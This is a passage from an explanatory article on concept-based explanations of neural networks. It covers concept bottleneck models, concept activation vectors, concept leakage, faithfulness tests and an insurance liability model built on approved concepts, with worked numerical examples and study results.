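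| Reported mean, all twelve | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The experts' feedback raised the mean from 0.539 to 0.613, a relative gain of about 13.57%. More than half of the net improvement across the twelve concepts came from "suspicious items", and four concepts got worse. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the experts had different ideas of what some concepts meant. In a preliminary test, the three experts' own accuracy was only 60% to 64%.

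The fall from 0.84 to 0.54 seems more informative than the later gain. The network had learned to reproduce the rules, but the rules were a poor guide to what analysts noticed. They were especially poor on signs of legitimacy, because the company had written them to catch fraud. All three legitimacy concepts stayed below 0.5 even after feedback, so the model tended to score them higher where the experts had not seen them. These scores would give an analyst little help in finding a reason to clear a payment, and might mislead them.

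Balayan and colleagues also chose their model by how much fraud it caught and considered the quality of the concepts only to break ties. They measured how well JOEL predicted concepts but did not test whether analysts who saw the concepts made better decisions.

### Letting a model propose the list

Taking concepts from a model's activations needs little expert time at the start and can reveal patterns that no expert would have listed, such as the basketball jerseys. But the developer can't specify the vocabulary in advance, and an idea that the model doesn't represent won't appear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that concepts drawn from images tend to miss context and abstract relations. The concepts' names are also guesses that are hard to verify, so De Santis and colleagues advise against using a sparse autoencoder's units directly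 as a bottleneck when interpretability is the main goal.

A language model can write a list of concepts at almost no cost, but the list may change from one run to the next. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five vocabularies for the same 100 image classes. They averaged 26 concepts per class before filtering and 17 afterwards, and overlapped only moderately. A reviewer could therefore see different reasons for the same prediction depending on which list the developer kept. Language models also suggest spurious or invented associations. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general ready-made lists gave accuracies two to three percentage points higher than lists from a language model.

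Accuracy is a weak test of a vocabulary, however. Tapli and colleagues trained bottleneck models on 100 classes of photographs, using terms from Roman law or random strings of letters as the "concepts". The models were still right more than 85% of the time. Many recent CBMs multiply a network's activations *f*(*x*) by one matrix to get concept scores, and multiply those by a second matrix to get the prediction:

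prediction = *W*₂(*W*₁*f*(*x*)) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*f*(*x*)

The two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix. With enough concepts, the model can do whatever an ordinary linear classifier can do with the same activations, and an irrelevant concept such as "jurisprudentes" works as well as a relevant one such as "striped". Tapli and colleagues suggest adding a non-linear step when computing the concept scores, so that an irrelevant list of concepts lowers accuracy, which reveals the problem.

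### Are labels from foundation models reliable?

Even with a good list, each case must still be labeled with the concepts it contains. Developers increasingly leave this to foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many uses. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined this step by itself. They had three models that handle both images and text label pictures that humans had already labeled with the same concepts. They measured precision, which falls when a model reports concepts that are absent, and recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are present.

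The results varied widely with the type of image. On birds, the best labeller reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrity faces, the best reached 0.69 and 0.67. On simple computer-generated shapes, the best reached only about 0.3 on both, perhaps because the pictures looked unlike anything in its training data. The three labellers are small by today's standards, and Debole and colleagues expect that bigger ones might do better, though they would need more computing power.

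Models with poor concept labels could still predict well. On the computer-generated shapes, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 on the final task, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on human labels, although it was far worse at detecting the concepts. A reviewer who found its predictions reliable would have no reason to suspect its explanations.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random labelling errors can cancel out over many training cases, while consistent ones teach the model the wrong concept. If the labeller always reports "sky" and "clouds" together, the model can't learn to tell them apart.

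Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two ways of correcting concepts in the robot pictures. A simulated expert and a language model each gave the right answer about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

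The most worrying result for reviewers in the same experiments is that rightly correcting a mistaken concept could make the prediction worse. When a foundation model had supplied the labels, setting concepts to their true values reduced the accuracy of a label-free CBM by about 15 percentage points on average. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the concept scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though none of the answers had changed. The model had evidently been using extra information in the exact scores, a case of concept leakage, and any correction removed it. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

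A small number of expert labels may substantially improve concept accuracy. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) used human labels for about 340 images in each of four datasets, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. Their method spreads each label to images that a foundation model represents as similar, and uses its own uncertainty to choose which concepts to ask the expert about next. On photographs of skin lesions, it scored about 0.67 for concept accuracy, compared with 0.42 for three methods that relied on foundation models alone. A concept bottleneck model trained on all the human labels scored 0.65. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) instead estimates how reliable each of a language model's labels is, so that training can account for it.

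### The same model, explained with different pictures

Methods that explain an existing model, such as those using concept activation vectors (CAVs), usually take their concepts from a separate collection of labelled images, called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two different probe datasets. The main concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with the first dataset, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with the second.

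The results of other methods also depended on the image collection. A technique that names individual units gave very different names to 60 of 123 units when the collection changed. One unit was "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, although they generally detected their concepts well. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the collections' contents are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. The researchers recommend choosing probe images that resemble the model's training data.

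Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether models could base their predictions on the concepts in these explanations. If a model recognises bathrooms by their toilets and showers, those objects should be easier for it to recognise than bathrooms. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a standard network's features and scored them on a scale where higher means easier to learn. "Bathroom" scored 43, "toilet" 40, "shower" 19 and "bathtub" 11. For each of the ten scene classes they examined, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. The median concept scored 7.6, against 37.5 for the median scene. These results make "bathroom, because toilet" a doubtful account of how the model works, though they don't prove that it ignores toilets, since the test used a different network.

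### How many concepts can people handle?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran an experiment with 125 people recruited online. In three of the groups, each person saw ten images and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which concepts were present. The display used these marks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and the participant then guessed which scene the model had predicted. The researchers used only images for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the model's prediction. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

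| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people took more than twice as long as with 8, overlooked more of what was in the picture, and guessed no better. Concepts also had little advantage over example images.

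The participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how many of the model's predictions each would account for. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% wanted 64. From these stated preferences, Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. But judging from the recognition figures, longer lists seem to cause problems well before they reach 32 concepts, at least when people have to check every item. Bogani and colleagues cited this study when they limited their displays to six concepts.

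The robot experiments give another reason to keep the number of checks small. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who judges each concept correctly 80% of the time and starts with the concepts most likely to change the prediction. With the complete list of seven concepts, the CBM's accuracy was 84.5% without any checks and 88.6% when the expert could check one concept per robot. It fell to 86.6% with up to three checks and 86.0% with up to seven. Presumably the extra checks gave the expert more chances to replace a correct value with a wrong one. A perfect expert did about equally well with one check as with seven.

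### Choosing which concepts to show

A reviewer can see just six of a model's 100 concepts, but which six depends on the selection rule. Sorting by activation puts the concepts the model detects most strongly first. In the Mill Road case, the top two would be "ran a red light" and "wet road". Sorting by contribution would replace "wet road" with "other driver speeding", which lowered the total more. A display that lists only reasons for the prediction would leave out both "wet road" and "other driver speeding".

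Showing the strongest concepts for and against a prediction gives the reviewer specific reasons they can dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the example of a "bedroom" prediction explained by 37 concepts with positive or negative weights. "Bed" counts 4.2 in favour, while "coffee table" counts 1.5 against, "sofa" 1.3 against, and so on down to "flower" at 0.1 against. The first few entries would let a reviewer see that a picture with a sofa and a coffee table might be a living room, and the last thirty would add little.

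A display can also select what the reviewer would consider relevant. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take this idea from research on how people explain things to each other. They also suggest selecting for abnormality, to show reasons the reviewer would find surprising, or for changeability, to show things a person could change, such as a loan applicant's number of credit enquiries.

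One study tested relevance with feature attributions rather than concepts, by highlighting words in film reviews. An AI predicted whether each review was positive or negative, and the ordinary explanation highlighted the ten most influential words. For the selective version, people first indicated which words mattered in a few sample reviews. A small model learned from their answers and greyed out highlighted words that they would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "movie".

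In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. People in the selective groups, who gave their own input beforehand, found the AI more useful than the control group did and felt they understood it better, but they also found the task more demanding. Their accuracy and over-reliance did not differ significantly from the control group's. Most mistakes were on two of the 20 reviews, so the choice of reviews may have hidden an effect.

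The second experiment had 161 participants and selected highlights using input from people in the first. When each participant saw a random set of reviews, selective highlights raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. The published figures imply that people accepted about 94% of the AI's correct predictions with ordinary highlights and 95% with selective ones, so selective highlights helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. With the original fixed set of 20 reviews, selective highlights again brought no significant improvement. The study also had no group that saw only the AI's label, so it can't show whether selective highlights are better than no highlights.

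The benefit probably came from removing the model's bad reasons. On reviews the AI got wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Removing bad reasons helps a reviewer judge the film review, but it makes the explanation less faithful to the prediction. If the word "this" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, that also suggests the model is unreliable. Lai and colleagues greyed such words out instead of deleting them, so participants could still see that the model had used them. For people looking for a model's faults, they suggest selecting for abnormality, which would rank "this" first.

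## How is the highlighted evidence picked, and is it what the model used?

The software picks the highlighted evidence for a concept by scoring candidates, such as sentences, image regions or similar images, and often shows only the one with the highest score. What the reviewer learns depends on what the score measures, how close the next-best score was, and whether the model used the evidence.

### The closest sentence

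Kenny and Shah highlight the sentence that best matches a concept's prototype. Their model has eight broad concepts, such as "insured vehicle liable", and works roughly like this:

1. Annotators mark the passages that express each concept in 2,000 accident statements.
2. A language model converts every marked passage into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the concept's prototype.
3. The model converts each sentence of a new statement in the same way and measures its distance *d* from every prototype.
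4. It turns the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest one for each concept. The sentence with that similarity becomes the highlight.
5. It multiplies each concept's similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get the prediction. An insurance expert decided in advance whether each weight would be positive or negative.

The formula for similarity is

similarity = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)]

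where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A sentence close to the prototype gets a high value, and a distant one gets a value near zero.

Take an invented statement of five sentences and a simplified model with two concepts. The table shows each sentence's similarity to both prototypes.

| Sentence | "Insured driver at fault" | "Other driver at fault" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I was heading home along Mill Road just before six. | 0.22 | 0.22 |
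| 2. The light was already red when I crossed the line. | 1.61 | 0.49 |
| 3. A van pulled out of Station Street while its light was red too. | 0.51 | 1.58 |
| 4. It hit my passenger door. | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 5. Nobody was hurt. | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If the weights are +1 and −1, the total is 1.61 − 1.58 = 0.03, which is just above zero, so the model predicts "liable". The display shows "insured driver at fault" and highlights sentence 2. The adjuster can't see that sentence 3 came within 0.03 of reversing the prediction. The squared distances behind the two top scores are 0.25 and 0.26. If the second had been 0.24, the model would have predicted "not liable" and highlighted the sentence about the van. Showing the best sentence for each side, with its score, would take one more line, and an adjuster who saw both might well decide that the drivers share the blame.

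Keeping only the highest similarity also means three sentences that each support a concept count no more than the best of them, so the adjuster can't tell whether the highlight is the only evidence or one piece of several.

The top concept may also be wrong. Kenny and Shah found that their model's most strongly activated concept matched the annotators' label 45.9% of the time, and that the labeled concept was among the top three 75.9% of the time. The labels themselves are uncertain. The two firms that supplied them agreed on both the concept and the exact passage in only 2.65% of cases, though this rose to 61.2% when one firm's passage only had to contain the other's.

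These figures are for a version that processes each sentence separately. Other versions ran the language model on the whole statement before dividing it into sentences. They predicted liability better, but their top concept was correct at most 20% of the time. In these versions, each sentence's numbers also reflect the sentences around it, so a single highlighted sentence explains the score less completely.

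### Heatmaps for one concept

A gradient map can score each pixel in an image by how much a small change to it would alter a concept's activation. This shows which pixels affect the detection of the concept, but not how the concept affects the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that covers both steps.

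Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends an older technique that starts with the score for the predicted class and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share to the units below in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, *z*ⱼ is its total input, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the part of that input that came from unit *i*. Suppose a unit that responds to fur accounts for 6 points of a "dog" score, and two units below it supplied two-thirds and one-third of its input. Those two units receive 4 and 2 points. CRP sets the relevance of all other units in the fur unit's layer to zero before passing relevance further down, so the heatmap shows only the pixels that contributed to those 6 points.

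Achtibat and colleagues apply this to a photograph of a woodpecker called a northern flicker. An ordinary heatmap mainly highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The separate maps show that the dotted pattern on the body contributed most. The researchers chose names such as "dots" and "red spot" themselves after looking at example images.

A display that shows only the top concept's map leaves out the concepts that counted against the prediction. In a photograph of a remote control, four units that respond to buttons were active in similar places. The two that respond to round buttons raised the score for "remote control", one that responds to keyboard layouts lowered it, and the fourth had no effect. A map of their activations would make all four seem to support the prediction.

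### Other images as evidence

Some explanations show other images that activate the model in a similar way. Müller and Klausing (2026) used this kind in *When more precision is worse*, for a simulated AI that judged whether people trespassing on railways were in danger. Such explanations usually show the images that most strongly activate a given unit of the model. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the unit contributed most to a prediction, because a unit can be highly active without affecting the outcome.

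The two rules can suggest different concepts. In one case, a network labelled a picture "safe" (the kind with a lock) partly because of a watermark across it. The example images for the units responsible suggested white strokes in general when ranked by activation, but white strokes in writing when ranked by contribution. One of these units also helped the network recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spiderwebs. A reviewer who saw only the top example might call the concept "whiskers" and not realise that the unit also responds to watermarks.

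### Concept leakage

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model used. The red-light highlight in the five-sentence example is faithful, because sentence 2 did produce the score for "insured driver at fault", but it is incomplete. Other highlights are plausible but wrong. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives the example of a model that detects "red fruit" from the fruit bowl. A reviewer who sees red fruit in the picture would agree with the concept and miss the problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a model designed to base each concept on the relevant part of the image.

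Even when the highlight is in the right place, the concept's score may carry information about something other than the concept, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model gives "ran a red light" a score of 0.92 when the statement mentions a police report and 0.97 when it doesn't. The display shows the concept as present either way. But the part of the model that makes the final prediction can learn to distinguish 0.92 from 0.97, and so use the police report even though no concept refers to it.

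Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the outcome as

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *Ĉ* is the model's representation of the concept, *C* is the true label and *Y* is the outcome. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, the score tells the model more about the outcome than the concept itself could. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

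Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that such leakage makes the final prediction misleading to interpret and that the obvious remedies don't fully work. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove it from the concept scores. They point out that training the final predictor on concept probabilities instead of true labels improves its predictions, but makes the concepts less accurate and corrections less useful. One cause they identify is a concept list missing information the task requires. They add a separate channel for that information and predict concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. If this works, a reviewer can read the score for "ran a red light" as being about that concept alone. The separate channel has no name,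 though, so part of the prediction remains unexplained.

Espinosa Zarlenga also counts such a channel as leakage, but argues for keeping it because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to them will often be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack (sufficiency) and each concept's contribution stays in the part of the model that changes when the concept is corrected (localisation). To encourage this, he penalises the model during training for wrong predictions made when every concept has its true value.

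He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with the same concepts, 500 extra unnamed units and the new penalty reached 73.3% and detected the concepts almost equally well. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as when he trained the low-leakage model twice. When he trained the larger model without the penalty, only two of the five matched.

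The shared weights are weaker evidence than they look, because five large weights can match while hundreds of small ones together decide the prediction. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must also come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that when the concept list is incomplete, the realistic alternative is a much less accurate model. This seems right, but because the explanation is partial, a reviewer should treat a concept's name as one reason among several. A display could help by showing how much of the score came from the unnamed units, like the remainder that HU-MCD calculates.

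Replacing a wrong concept with the right one in such a model can also make its predictions much worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly does. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of its co-authors, had already acknowledged that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on how the final predictor uses the concepts. When a reviewer changes a concept, the unnamed units keep their old values, so the predictor receives a combination that may never have appeared in training.

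Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds with 50 concepts, correcting them one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 made predictions slightly better on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each harmful correction reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was small on average, but it would affect reviewers who stop after correcting two or three concepts.

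### Concept vectors that mean something else

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson's (2024) doctoral thesis at Oxford, examines three problems with methods that use concept activation vectors (CAVs). It uses Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes. Nicolson controlled which shapes appeared and what defined each class, so he knew which concepts an accurate model needed.

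A vector can be entangled, meaning that it stands for several concepts at once. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. A model trained on these pictures learned to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant, and found every one in the test set. But the vector for "red" had come to resemble the one for "triangle", so TCAV gave "red" a high score for that class, which would wrongly suggest that redness was a reason for the model's predictions.

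Vectors for the same concept can also disagree between layers. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the vectors in an earlier and a later layer, *a*₁ and *a*₂ a case's activations there, and *f* the part of the network in between. The vectors have the same effect if

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

for every case. Nicolson proves that this requires *f* to have a very special form, which a real network is unlikely to have. In practice, even vectors optimised to agree did not do so fully. For one class in Elements, TCAV suggested that the concept "cross" raised the score in one layer and lowered it in the next, although the vectors in every layer detected crosses with over 93% accuracy. A reviewer would see a reason for the prediction or a reason against it, depending on which layer the developer chose.

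Finally, a vector can depend on where the concept appears. If the stripes in the example pictures are all on the left, the vector stands for "stripes on the left", and a display that labels it "striped" omits the position. Nicolson checks for this by measuring how large the vector's values are at each position in the image. If a concept can appear anywhere, the values should be about equal across positions.

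### The melanoma example

To see how these problems might affect a medical application, Nicolson trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or benign. He fitted CAVs for clinical concepts, such as "irregular streaks", and for three things that shouldn't matter: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

In the first results, the irregular or atypical versions of the clinical concepts had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores were mostly consistent across layers. There was little sign that the network relied on the ruler or the dark edges.

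The clinical vectors were poor, however. When Nicolson used random photographs as the contrasting examples, the vectors detected their concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Using photographs without the concept raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson suspects this is because both were fitted against the same contrasting photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already shown that CAVs depend on the choice of images. Nicolson concludes that neither set of clinical vectors can support a meaningful explanation, though a doctor who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

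Results from one layer suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely, while results from another suggested that it made the prediction less likely. The two layers' vectors detected rulers about equally well, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either one. The vector for "dark borders" mainly reflected the top edge of the picture. Nicolson flipped some of the example photographs to correct this, which made the vector more accurate but did little to reduce the imbalance.

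Nicolson recommends testing several layers, checking whether the similarities between related concepts are plausible, and mapping where each concept's vector is strongest. These checks are for the developer, because a reviewer sees only the concept's name and has no access to its vector.

### Testing faithfulness

One way to test a highlight is to remove it and run the model again. If you delete sentence 2 from the five-sentence statement, the best remaining match for "insured driver at fault" scores 0.51. The total falls from 0.03 to −1.07 and the prediction flips, so sentence 2 passes the test. Deleting sentence 3 instead raises the total to 0.92, which shows how much it had counted against the prediction. Testing only the highlighted sentence would miss this. Removal can also understate a highlight's importance, because if two sentences express the same concept, the model can still rely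 on one after the other is deleted.

Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on the network that had recognised a safe partly by its watermark. They switched off the 20 units most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and recorded how confident the network was in its top classes. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without it, whereas someone looking at a heatmap centred on the watermark could easily conclude that it was essential.

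With a concept bottleneck model, researchers can instead change a concept's value and check whether the prediction responds as an expert would expect. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Verghese and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should try correcting some of the concepts as well as all of them at once. Researchers can also test for leakage by replacing exact scores with yes-or-no answers, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with the robots.

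Both tests compare an explanation with a model whose reasons nobody knows for certain. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue. Kim and colleagues did so with captions, and Nicolson entered a competition in which the organisers had hidden 16 triggers in an image classifier. One trigger made the classifier label any picture containing a fork "cicada", so a faithful explanation of that label should mention forks. Nicolson's method, which creates concept vectors from words instead of example images, came third.

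Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it. They then showed people explanations of predictions on bordered images and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction. They tested five explanation methods, each with its own group of 25 people. The table shows the results for three of the methods.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
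|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, an ordinary heatmap | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients, shown as a heatmap | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. CRP did best, but people who saw its explanations still blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had not affected the prediction. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance and reported the highest confidence of any group. Participants knew which cue to look for, which made the task much easier than noticing an unexpected one during ordinary review. A thick black border is also unusually obvious, so a method that reveals it may still miss subtler cues.

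## What happened when insurance claims adjusters were shown concept highlights?

Kenny and Shah built their model of accident statements for insurance, where some reasons for a decision are not allowed. An insurer can hold a driver liable for running a red light, but not for her gender or nationality. A company can give its adjusters a list of acceptable reasons and ask which one applied. A neural network trained on past decisions, however, will learn whatever predicts those decisions, and its output doesn't show what that was. If earlier adjusters treated foreign drivers more harshly, the network may do the same without anyone noticing.

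Making the network understandable wouldn't solve this by itself, because nationality is an understandable feature. Kenny and Shah therefore separate the features people can understand from the smaller set that is also legal to use, and try to make the model base its predictions only on the smaller set. They measured how much this reduced accuracy, then gave the model to eight people who process claims for a living.

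Kenny and Shah posted the paper on 12 December 2024. *In Pursuit of Regulatable LLMs*, their 2023 workshop paper, had proposed a similar system that also gave counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to change. The later model does not provide these explanations. As of April 2026, Kenny's list of selected publications included neither a revised version of the 2024 paper nor a larger trial with adjusters.

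### Eight approved concepts

An insurance expert defined eight concepts, four for each driver. Two outside firms then marked the passages that expressed them in 2,000 statements, which produced these numbers of labels:

| Concept | Insured driver | Other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Liable | 609 | 712 |
| Not liable | 501 | 388 |
| Took defensive action | 503 | 456 |
| Took no defensive action | 461 | 501 |

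That makes 4,131 labels, or about two per statement. The two firms rarely agreed on both the concept and the exact passage, but Kenny and Shah pooled both firms' labels to get as many examples as possible, so disputed labels also helped to define the concepts.

Kenny and Shah chose concepts much broader than "ran a red light" so that they would apply to more accidents. Narrower concepts would have divided the 609 examples of a liable insured driver among red lights, tailgating and every other mistake a driver can make. But four of the eight concepts restate the verdict. An adjuster who sees "liable" explained by "insured driver liable" learns nothing from the concept and has to find the reason in the highlighted sentence.

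The model is a set of extra layers on top of BERT, a language model from 2018. To train it, Kenny and Shah used an insurer's records of 150,000 accidents, each with a statement and a percentage for the insured driver's liability. They counted 0% as "not liable", 100% as "liable" and everything in between as "split", and kept 14,000 statements of each kind. The extra layers reduce the 768 numbers with which BERT represents a sentence to 16 and learn by minimising

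verdict error + average concept error

The first term pushes the model towards the right verdict. The second pushes each marked passage towards the prototype of its own concept.

An expert initially sets each weight between a concept and a verdict to +1 or −1, and training can change its size but not its sign. The model therefore can't learn to treat "insured driver liable" as a reason to clear the insured driver.

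### One statement, three possible verdicts

The earlier example with two concepts left out the split verdict. Here is another invented statement, this time scored on all eight:

> I pulled out of the car park without looking. I never touched the brake. The other driver was on her phone and didn't slow down either.

The first sentence is the closest match for "insured driver liable", with a similarity of 1.6. The table multiplies this and seven other made-up scores by weights of +1 or −1. The signs for the split verdict are a guess at what an expert would choose.

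| Concept | Score | Towards "liable" | Towards "split" | Towards "not liable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured driver liable | 1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Insured driver not liable | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Insured driver took defensive action | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Insured driver took no defensive action | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Other driver liable | 1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
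| Other driver not liable | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Other driver took defensive action | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Other driver took no defensive action | 0.9 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 3.7 | −0.5 |

The model predicts a split. A display limited to the strongest concept would show "insured driver liable" and highlight the first sentence, which supports full liability just as well as a split. The four concepts about the insured driver add the same 2.1 points to "liable" and to "split", so the choice between those two verdicts depends entirely on the other driver, whom the display doesn't mention. An adjuster could reasonably conclude that the model had made a mistake.

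### The cost in accuracy

The original BERT classifier, with no restriction on what it used, was right about 68.68% of the test statements. With the approved concepts, accuracy fell to 60.75%, which means about a quarter more errors. Guessing among three equally common verdicts would give 33%. Kenny and Shah repeated the experiment on public beer reviews, which the model had to sort into high and low ratings using ten concepts such as aroma and taste, each in a positive and a negative form. Accuracy there fell from 84.16% to 77.41%. The two drops average 7.34 percentage points, which they call the "regulation performance trade-off".

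Most of that drop probably has little to do with which concepts the law permits. Kenny and Shah also trained versions without human labels, in which the model learned its own prototypes and no expert fixed the signs. The table gives the liability results for models that processed each sentence separately and for the simplest of the three methods that processed the whole statement first.

| Model | Verdicts correct | Top concept correct |
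|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 68.7% | |
| Whole statement, own prototypes | 69.0% | 12.3% |
| Whole statement, approved concepts | 66.3% | 19.8% |
| Separate sentences, own prototypes | 63.3% | 7.3% |
| Separate sentences, approved concepts | 60.8% | 45.9% |

The model did as well as the original when it used its own prototypes and processed the whole statement. Processing sentences separately lowered the score by more than five points, which makes sense because a sentence such as "It had been red for a while" means little without the one before it. Requiring approved concepts and fixed signs lowered the score by another 2.5 points with separate sentences and by 2.7 points with whole statements.

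An insurer that only wanted its model to use approved concepts might therefore choose the whole-statement version, which loses just 2.4 points of accuracy. But in that version, the top concept matched the annotators' label only a fifth of the time. The version that loses more accuracy picks the right concept more often and highlights a sentence that can stand on its own.

Kenny and Shah also give a theoretical argument for the trade-off. A model that can use any feature could use only the permitted ones, so a model restricted to those can at best equal it. This holds for the best possible model of each kind, but a restriction can help a real model by keeping it from learning accidental patterns in its training data. One of the versions with approved concepts classified 85.05% of the beer reviews correctly, slightly more than the original classifier. The paper's discussion attributes this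 figure to models without human concepts, but its results list it among the models with them. The top concept in that version was right only about 20% of the time, so the model hardly used the concepts as people understood them.

Other work suggests that the loss of accuracy from using concepts can be reduced. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes text classifiers that predict from named concepts and remain competitive with unrestricted models. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* attributes much of the usual loss to choosing a limited list of concepts beforehand, and eight broad concepts are a very limited list. Its method has a language model keep searching for better ones. But in a regulated business, someone would still have to approve each concept the language model found, and the search could easily turn up one that predicts past decisions well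 but is a forbidden ground for making them.

### Does the model rest on permitted grounds?

The model bases its prediction on eight approved concepts, but each concept's score comes from a numerical summary of a whole sentence. That summary may also reflect the driver's gender or how well they write English. If the passages that annotators marked "insured driver liable" came disproportionately from people writing in a second language, the concept's prototype could represent their writing style as well as their driving. Two drivers who described the same mistake, one in more fluent English than the other, would then get different scores for the same approved concept. This is a form of concept leakage, and fixing the sign of the concept's weight doesn't prevent it.

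An insurer could test whether a driver's gender or nationality affects the model's scores by changing only that detail in a statement. Kenny and Shah report no such test. As evidence that the model uses the concepts properly, they report that its top concept matched the annotators' label 45.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking one of eight at random.

They consider 45.9% strong because it is three-quarters of the 61.2% rate at which the two firms agreed with each other, which they call a "theoretical ceiling". But a model can match each firm more often than the firms match each other. Suppose each firm is right 78% of the time, independently of the other, and they never make the same mistake. They would agree on about 61% of labels (0.78 × 0.78), while a perfect model would match 78% of each firm's labels, and 45.9% is less than three-fifths of that. Either way, an auditor who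 wanted to know why the insurer had found a driver liable would often see a concept that a human annotator wouldn't have chosen.

### The pilot with adjusters

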